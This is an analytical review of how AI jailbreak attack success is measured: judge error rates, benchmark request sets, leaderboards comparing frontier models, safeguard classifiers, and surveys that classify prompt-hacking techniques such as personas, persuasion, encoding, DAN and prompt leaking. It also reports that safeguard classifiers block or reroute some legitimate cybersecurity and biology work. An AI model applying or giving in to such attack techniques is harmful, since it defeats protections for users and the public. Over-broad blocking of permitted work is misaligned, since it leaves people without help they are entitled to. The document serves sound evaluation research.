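$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

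Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose both models comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge correctly counts 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. For the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, and the reported success rate is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

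In practice, judges' errors differ from model to model. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 0.15 on those from DeepSeek-7B, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chouldechova's group also cite an attack with a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

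Wan's group found another reversal. Their annotator saw little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3 under GCG, with success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool 3.5% and 7.7%. (The classifier's gap could be chance.)

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

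But the error rates have to be measured on answers similar to the ones being judged. On Gao's data, HarmBench's classifier found 97% of the successes and wrongly counted about 16% of the failures as successes. On Wan's data, it found only 27 of 48 successes (56%) and wrongly counted 0.6% of the failures. Correcting Wan's result with Gao's error rates would give an impossible success rate of about minus 16%. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, but this has the same problem because precision depends on how common successes are. It also ignores the successes the judge missed.

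False positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. A judge that mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, with independent errors, will report at least one success on about 63% of requests for which all 100 attempts failed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when a model judged the answers. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

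### Compliance or harm?

Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of success rather than errors. Wan's group reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the decision to the judging model, and 23 gave no definition. To judge attacks, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used phrase lists and 13 used people, with some papers using more than one of these.

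A judge can score an attack by whether the model followed the request or by whether the output could cause harm. HarmBench takes the first approach, so a clear attempt to write malicious code on request counts as a success even if the code contains errors. Mazeika's group chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its ability, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it codes badly. The rule suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training holds, but it can overstate what an attacker would gain.

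Wan's group used different standards for different requests. For weapons or hacking, any set of steps counted as a success, whether or not the steps would work. For fake news, the result had to be plausible enough to do harm. Llama-3 answered one fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier labeled it parody. Either verdict is defensible, but readers can't tell from the resulting success rate which one the study adopted.

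Even with the judge and its instructions fixed, researchers have to choose a cutoff score above which an attack counts as successful. When one of Wan's judges rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The cutoff mattered much less for a judge that used a 0-to-10 scale, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

### Are the requests really harmful?

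Even with a perfect judge, a study's success rate can be misleading if its requests are repetitive or harmless. A language model wrote the requests in AdvBench, the set that the papers in Wan's review reused most. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that is well trained to refuse those requests gets credit for it 24 times. Many researchers avoid this by using a subset of 50 requests without near-duplicates.

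HarmBench has 510 requests, which its developers call behaviours. Of these, 400 are text-only and 110 come with an image. The developers summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed those with common legitimate purposes. When a request is for copyrighted text, a program checks whether the answer reproduces the original, because it is hard to tell an attempt to copy a song from a song in the same style. The developers set aside 100 requests for tuning attacks, so that researchers can test their methods on requests that were not used for tuning.

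Background material makes 100 of the requests more specific. One request gives the model a voter's profile and asks for a personalised email with a false claim about an election. In a small test, a member of Mazeika's group could answer 10 of 20 AdvBench requests by searching Google, but none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with background material. If an answer is easy to find online, a jailbreak that produces it adds little to what an attacker can already do.

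StrongREJECT is a set of 313 requests in six categories. Souly's group wanted questions that a person with internet access could answer competently within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but a high score is then evidence of weak refusals more than of real danger. The group confirmed that models from the major companies refused every request when asked without a jailbreak. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, but it pairs them with matching harmless ones, which can expose a defence that refuses too much.

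Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks using 160 requests that had not undergone such checks. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova's group compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate, and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

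Many of these requests ask whether a model *can* do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials for particular groups. Llama 3 said it could and asked for details, but wrote no materials. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling voters, the model produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. Chu's group had concluded that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political activities despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but much of that success was on requests that hardly tested the ban.

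Differences between categories are also hard to interpret when nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may do worse on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests are milder.

### Answers that comply but don't help

An attack can get past a model's refusal and still produce nothing useful. One paper reported 43% success on GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and its example seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions. Souly's group later tried to reproduce the result, but the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

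They designed the StrongREJECT score to catch such cases. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 5 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. A willing but incoherent answer scores 0, the same as a refusal. This is the rubric that came second in Mu's comparison.

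Souly's group tested the StrongREJECT rubric and other automated judges on 1,361 answers that people had rated for harmfulness, with the ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. On average, a phrase list scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did, the GPT-4 judge from the PAIR paper scored them 0.15 higher, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 lower. The average scores from HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

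Jailbreaks seem to produce empty answers partly because they make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly's group applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which it had no reason to refuse. A loss of ability is plausible for a cipher or a translation, where the model must also decode the request, but it doesn't happen with every attack. PAIR and PAP, which both produce readable English, were among the most effective attacks by the group's own score.

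Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect a ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in three ways. The strictest test of usefulness was an adapted StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives average success rates for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
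| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks when judged by refusal phrases and last when judged by the rubric. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. PAP rose from seventh by refusal phrases to first by the rubric. The researchers did not label the answers by hand, so the rubric's figures may not be accurate, and the classifier may have given DeepInception a zero because it has trouble judging fiction.

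The rubric can also give a wrong answer a high score, because it scores answers on how specific and convincing they are. Only an expert or a practical test could catch confidently written instructions that would fail, and few research groups can safely run such a test on the most dangerous subjects.

A model can give empty answers to some jailbreaks and still be unsafe. Souly's group calculated that if an attacker tried every jailbreak the group tested and kept the best answer to each request, the average StrongREJECT score would be at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B.

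### What a trustworthy report should disclose

Chouldechova, Gao, Nguyen and Wan each recommend ways to make success rates easier to check. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests that a study should report:

- its definition of success, including whether a failed attempt at a harmful task counts
- the full set of requests, and how often the model answers them with no attack
- the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff, and what happened when it refused to grade
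- the number of attempts per request and the maximum length of an answer
- the judge's true and false positive rates on human-labelled answers from the same experiment, separately for each model and attack
- the main comparison repeated with a second judge of a different kind

Labelling a sample by hand probably takes the most work, and a small sample leaves the judge's error rate very uncertain. On the 100 expert-labelled answers, GPT-4 wrongly marked 3 of the 62 failed attacks as successes, a false positive rate of 4.8% with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%. If an attack truly succeeded on 1% of requests, a false positive rate in that range could produce a reported success rate of about 3% to 14%.

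## Why do success rates differ so much between models?

Judges, requests and attempt budgets can each shift a success rate by tens of percentage points, so two models' rates are comparable only if the same people attacked both in the same way. Several groups have tested current models this way and still found very large differences. In July 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others.

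### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks built from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack uses one of 23 techniques that can carry a harmful request on their own, such as presenting the request as the missing part of a document. It may also add a persona, invented examples of compliance, an encoding or a follow-up question. A program combined the techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

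The 360 harmful requests are split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half have an obviously harmful purpose, and half ask for specialised technical details that have little legitimate use. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others. They dropped it if it failed on more than half at either stage.

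| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer got these results mostly by reusing a few effective techniques and leaving out ineffective ones. Both sets of attacks did best in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited known weak spots more than uncovered new ones. The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

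The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average over all the universal jailbreaks found, and it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber, which it calls Grok's weakest domain. But when Timm's group estimated the cost for an attacker who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal one, cyber cost $206, more than chemical ($102), radiological and nuclear ($136) or explosives ($164). The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, although the technical report lists no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

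The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. It assumes that about 0.3% of random attacks work, a rate that 1,000 failed attempts can't rule out. The bound depends on how many attacks the researchers tried, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### What the leaderboard can miss

All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. Timm's group left out methods that search for a prompt against a live target, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Attackers who adapt to a model generally do better than fixed tests suggest, so a score of zero here is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. The announcement likewise calls the leaderboard "a floor" and cautions against treating it as proof that a model is safe.

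The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also missed many successes. It rated each answer for compliance, relevance and amount of harmful content, and an answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. For answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it missed 24.7% of the real successes.

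An error of that size matters a lot with a 75% threshold. If the misses on Gemini had fallen evenly across attacks and requests, an attack would have needed a true success rate of almost 100% to score 75%. 231 of the expert attacks reached the threshold, so the misses must have been uneven, but the counts for Gemini and Grok are probably still too low.

The judge's miss rate is unknown for the Claude and GPT models. The human-labelled sample included 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but none counted as a success after a second review, so there were no successes to test the judge on. Still, the judge is unlikely to have missed a large number of jailbreaks, since a true success rate above about 4% would probably have produced at least one success in each set of 100.

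### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its experts needed more and more time to find them for certain models and types of request.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The AI Security Institute's team jailbroke the older one in about ten minutes and needed more than seven hours for the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

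The comparison involves only two models, and the team needed only ten minutes partly because it already knew a public attack that worked. A developer can produce much of such an increase in time by blocking known attacks. But the institute's methods improved over the two years, so the newer model faced better-equipped attackers. Davies calls time a rough measure.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros. A model can resist 1,500 fixed attacks and still fail against experts who spend a day studying it. Davies gave his talk in December 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so his statement that every model had been broken doesn't cover it. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating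 how severe a jailbreak is, which might help settle such disputes.

### Training the model and filtering around it

Outsiders usually attack a model's safety training and its safeguard classifiers together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes.

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, give some figures for how well training alone protects against jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product.

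The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed test prompts specifically to break its earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise particular attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in training. It also ran conversations in which the attacker responded to the model's answers, and counted unsafe help in any attempt as a failure. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in these tests too.

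GPT-5.6 Sol let through about two in five of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks when its training was the only safeguard, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete product, which also uses classifiers. The two tests used different prompts, so their results don't show exactly how much the classifiers helped. But a gap this wide suggests that they provided much of the protection.

Timm and colleagues also sent harmful requests repeatedly, with no attack applied, to measure how often each company's interface blocked them before the model generated anything. The table averages their results for the two kinds of request.

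| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four interfaces blocked most of the requests, and the only one in which random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for any model. This is fairly good evidence that blocking works, though companies may also train their models harder on biology.

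Blocking before generation doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked hardly any of the plain chemical requests, yet the researchers found no universal chemical jailbreak for it. Its training, or a filter that acts later, must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5's interface blocked 39% of chemical requests, but attackers could still find a universal jailbreak for about $100. A classifier that detects plain requests may miss disguised ones, and the table covers only plain requests.

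A cleaner experiment would attack one model with and without its classifiers. Anthropic's releases would allow this. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model in two forms, and Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

### Refusing to engage

Attacks on a model can have a low success rate because its answers are safe or because it often gives no answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* distinguishes these two causes for three Anthropic models. It tested all three on the same harmful intents with two attacks: TAP, which searches through variants of a prompt, and PAP, which makes a single attempt at persuasion. A response counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

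| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a response | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a response | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 has the lowest overall attack success rate, but it returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts. When it did respond to TAP attempts, it gave harmful answers nearly as often as Opus 4.8. The empty responses could just as easily have come from a classifier as from the model. The source hardly matters for safety, but it does matter for predicting what would happen if an attacker found a way past the block.

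The models differ much more clearly in their resistance to persuasion. PAP had failed on every request to the earliest Claude models and almost never worked on Fable 5, but it did nearly as well as TAP on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* treats the change in Fable 5.1 as a real decline in robustness.

That may be right, but the attacker changed along with the target. An older Qwen model wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one wrote those for Fable 5.1. The paper argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates for both attacks about equally, but the rate for persuasion rose far more. Earlier retests of PAP weaken this argument because they suggest that its success depends heavily on which model rewrites the prompts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether the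 change in attacker caused the increase.

TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A better attacker can't explain this drop, so the newer model became safer in this area, even if it became less safe in others.

### What classifiers cost users

Blocking also affects people with legitimate requests. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the product routes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, without those safeguards, scores far higher on tasks such as developing exploits. Most customers therefore don't get the improved cybersecurity ability, including those who wanted it for defence.

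Biology is affected too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions gets the user moved to Opus 4.8.

OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even some that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. It expects them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. If a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through the API ends.

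FAR.AI's test doesn't measure how often models block harmless requests, because Timm's group sent only harmful ones. An interface that blocked everything would have matched Fable 5's 100% in every domain. A leaderboard that paired harmful requests with harmless ones, as JailbreakBench does, would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

### Protected and unprotected subjects

A model's safeguards can be strong on one subject and weak on another. Davies says his team needed about five hours to break one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies choosing to protect certain subjects more heavily. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's report even though people post its offensive output on social media within hours of its release.

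Successive versions of Grok show how targeted this work can be. The red-teamer found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which include explosives and hacking, Timm and colleagues found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

Anthropic's models are also unevenly protected. Across the two attacks, the success rate on cybersecurity requests was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 21.7% of misinformation attempts, more than either of the other two models. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of psychological manipulation attempts, the highest rate for any subject in the study.

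Concentrating on weapons makes sense if a developer has limited resources, because a working recipe for a pathogen could do far more damage than an offensive poem. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of subjects in the test, and a set of mostly weapons requests will favour developers who have concentrated on weapons.

### Open weights

All the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard are closed, so users can't remove the classifiers around them. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change.

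Open models aren't always easy to jailbreak through prompts, though. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, publishes a monthly security score called CASI, on which a higher number means a more resistant model. Its *Adversarial Tales* (July 2026) notes that one open model had reached scores that only closed models had achieved a few months earlier. Another new open model, GLM-5.2, was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in capability but had a CASI score of only 46.58.

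The better open model is useful to a company that wants to run a chatbot on its own computers and worries about misuse by customers, who can only send prompts. It gives much less protection against someone who downloads the weights.

### Reasoning

Users can often turn a model's reasoning on or off, or choose how much of it the model does. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models, including Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Turning Grok's reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.8 percentage points, with the rest of the test unchanged. This is probably the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes because it compares a model with itself, though it covers only one model.

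Timm and colleagues also say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to detect a manipulative prompt and a monitoring system has more text in which to spot a problem. But the two models they broke, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were both running at the highest level of reasoning available. Reasoning can even help an attacker, as it did when Zhan and colleagues put forged turns in the tool results of a small Qwen model.

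Switching reasoning off usually makes answers faster and cheaper, but developers who do this may not realise that it can also change how easily users can jailbreak the product.

### General capability

A more capable model should in principle be better at seeing through a trick. Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice.

Davies used data from a competition, run by his institute and the AI testing company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many different models. He compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but capability, as measured by GPQA, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.097).

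Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship. They used 22 open models, retrained to remove their refusals, to attack 29 target models. Both attackers and targets had scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The targets' scores accounted for 83% of the variation in their vulnerability, after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were far more resistant than their scores predicted.

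The researchers then modelled success as a function of the gap between attacker and target. With *a* and *t* for the two scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, the gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the typical curve across their targets is

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The curve predicts that an attacker scoring 0.62, about the level of the best one in the study, would succeed 68% of the time against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against an equally capable target, and 5% against a target that scores 0.85. If the curve holds, an attacker of fixed ability would become less effective as more capable models come out, and a stronger open model would make every existing product less safe.

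The two findings can both be true because the attackers were different. The leading models in Panfilov's study were more capable than any of the models attacking them, whereas Davies's data came from human competitors. Panfilov's group predict that people will also lose their advantage once models surpass them, but that prediction extrapolates well beyond the attackers they tested.

The effect of capability is also hard to separate from that of safety training, because newer models tend to have more of both. Four early Llama models were unusually resistant to jailbreaks. Panfilov's group suspect that Llama 2's training made it refuse too much in general, and that Llama 3 8B was trained on adversarial prompts. Later Llama models were more capable but lacked this extra resistance, so the developer's training choices evidently mattered more than capability.

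Leaderboard results also suggest that developers' effort explains the differences better than model capability does. In July 2026, F5 Labs found that the average performance of the latest flagship models ranged from about 38% to 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the live version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is now third with 93.31. Claude Sonnet 5's score has also risen by about five points since July, so the scale may have shifted a little, but not enough to explain Grok's 77-point rise. If the scores are roughly right, Grok's developer went from one of the weakest results to one of the strongest within a few versions.

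### When tests rank models differently

The choice of test can change which model looks safest. In Cisco's comparison, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, but at least one other model had a lower multi-turn rate than its 11.16%. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate was only slightly higher than Claude's, at 2.74%, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice Claude's, at 24.68%.

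For eight of the 15 models, the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points. In longer conversations, the rate rose by more than 54 points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Someone who chose a chatbot based on a single-turn test could easily pick one that can be jailbroken with a few follow-up questions.

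GPT-5.4's rank varies even more between organisations. It is fourth on F5 Labs' live leaderboard, with a score of 93.21, but 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* list it as the riskiest of 26 models. It failed 492 of 0DIN's 1,385 probes (36%), compared with 34% for Grok 4.20, 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. 0DIN builds its probes from exploits that researchers have already confirmed, so the probes may work best against the models people were attacking when they found those exploits, much as OpenAI's fixed prompts worked best against its own older models.

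A result is more convincing when it appears in several tests that work differently. Anthropic's models did well against FAR.AI's combined techniques, Cisco's conversations and the literary rewrites by Galisai and colleagues, and they hold several of the top places on F5 Labs' leaderboard. Google's Gemini models did badly in the first three tests. These results are for particular versions, though, and a company's next model can do much better or much worse, as the changes from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 show.

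## What do surveys of prompt hacking conclude?

Surveys of prompt hacking sort published attacks into types, and some rerun the attacks under the same conditions. There are many such surveys. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares itself with 26 other surveys, benchmarks and toolkits. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey paper in computer security.) *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification partly on attacks by students. The table compares these two surveys with three others.

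| Survey | Scope | Test | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rababah and colleagues | Jailbreaking, injection and leaking | 7 chat products, 7 harmful questions | Newer products resist jailbreaks better |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Prompting in general, with a section on security | No attacks | Prompt hacking is probably impossible to stop entirely |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts, in seven families | 48 students attacking one small model | A list of techniques helps a model detect attacks |
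| Xu and colleagues | Jailbreaks, defences and judges | 13 attacks on 10 models, 5 defences on 2 | Some recent models are much more robust, but none fully |
| Hong and colleagues | 272 studies of prompt security | 20 attacks on 11 models, 9 defences | A success rate depends on the whole test set-up |

### Five classes of response

A pass/fail score hides the reason an attack failed. Rababah and colleagues therefore sort responses into five classes:

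- an irrelevant answer
- a refusal on safety grounds
- a failure to process the prompt because it is too long
- a partial answer
- a full answer

The researchers asked seven chat products seven questions about illegal acts, using two kinds of jailbreak, the DAN persona and "pretending", which sets the question in an imaginary scenario. They counted both partial and full answers as successes.

| Product | DAN | Pretending |
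|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0% | 0% |
| Copilot | 0% (all too long) | 0% |
| Perplexity | 0% | 0% |
| YouChat | 0% (half too long) | 100% (all partial) |
| ChatSonic | 0% (half too long) | 0% (all irrelevant) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 50% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 36% | 0% |

The classes are useful for interpreting success rates. Copilot rejected every DAN prompt because of its length, so its 0% success rate is not evidence of good safety training. YouChat's success rate for pretending could be 100% or 0%, depending on whether a partial answer counts as a success.

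Seven questions are too few to estimate success rates precisely. ChatGPT-3.5 answered all seven pretending prompts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 65% to 100%. Gemini answered none, which gives an interval of 0% to 35%. The DAN percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests two prompts for each question. ChatGPT-4's 36% would then be five successes in 14, with an interval of 16% to 61%. The questions also overlap, since three are about explosives or guns and two are about malware.

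Rababah and colleagues conclude that new models are secure against both jailbreaks, which is hard to square with ChatGPT-4's result for DAN.

The paper defines prompt injection as using untrusted text to override a developer's instructions, but its two tests of injection don't do this and are closer to jailbreaks. One asks the reverse of a forbidden question, such as how to take a device apart instead of how to build it, so the answer may not be harmful. The other asks for code that assembles a forbidden word from separate letters and then continues the text.

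Gemini, which had resisted every jailbreak, answered two of the seven reversed questions. ChatGPT-3.5 answered all seven and ChatGPT-4 answered six, a difference the researchers take as a sign of improved defences. With the letter-by-letter code, ChatGPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT-3.5, giving at least a partial answer to five questions instead of one.

To test prompt leaking, the researchers simply asked each product to reveal its prompt. Every product except Copilot revealed at least part of one. The rates are all 0%, 50% or 100%, so they probably ran only two trials per product.

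### Harms beyond forbidden answers

Schulhoff and colleagues narrowed 4,247 records to 1,565 papers for *The Prompt Report*. They were looking for papers on prompting techniques, so their section on security is an overview rather than a systematic review of attacks. They treat leaking as a privacy risk that results from prompt hacking, while Rababah and colleagues treat it as a third type of attack.

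Another privacy risk is that a model may reveal its training data. When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output text it had been trained on. Users have also gotten some company chatbots to agree to sell a product at a very low price. When models generate code, they sometimes invent the names of software packages. An attacker can exploit this without a jailbreak by publishing malicious code under those names and waiting for someone to install it.

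Schulhoff and colleagues call prompt hacking an unsolved problem that is probably impossible to solve entirely. They cite a study of hundreds of thousands of malicious prompts in which no defence based on added instructions was fully secure. They think separate detectors generally work better. This is good evidence that the problem was unsolved in 2024, but weaker evidence that it can't be solved. Theorems from Wolf's and Chen's groups offer some support for the claim that it can't be, but they don't show how small the remaining risk could be.

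### Seven families of technique

Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome each spend two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a hidden word. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each one with the techniques used, which they grouped into seven families.

| Family | What the attacker does | Success rate |
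|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false premises, bad examples or gradual steps to the conversation | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or a story | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses reasons, authority, emotion or pressure | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with complex or divided tasks | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 11.9% |
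| Privilege escalation | Claims special access, or that the model is already unlocked | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 9.4% |

("Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data. Here it affects only the conversation.)

Requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, so the techniques seemed to help. Their ranking is much less certain, because the Wilson intervals for the top and bottom families overlap (13% to 23% and 6% to 15%), most conversations used several techniques, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Students got past an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt 48% of the time, far more often than they succeeded at the other tasks.

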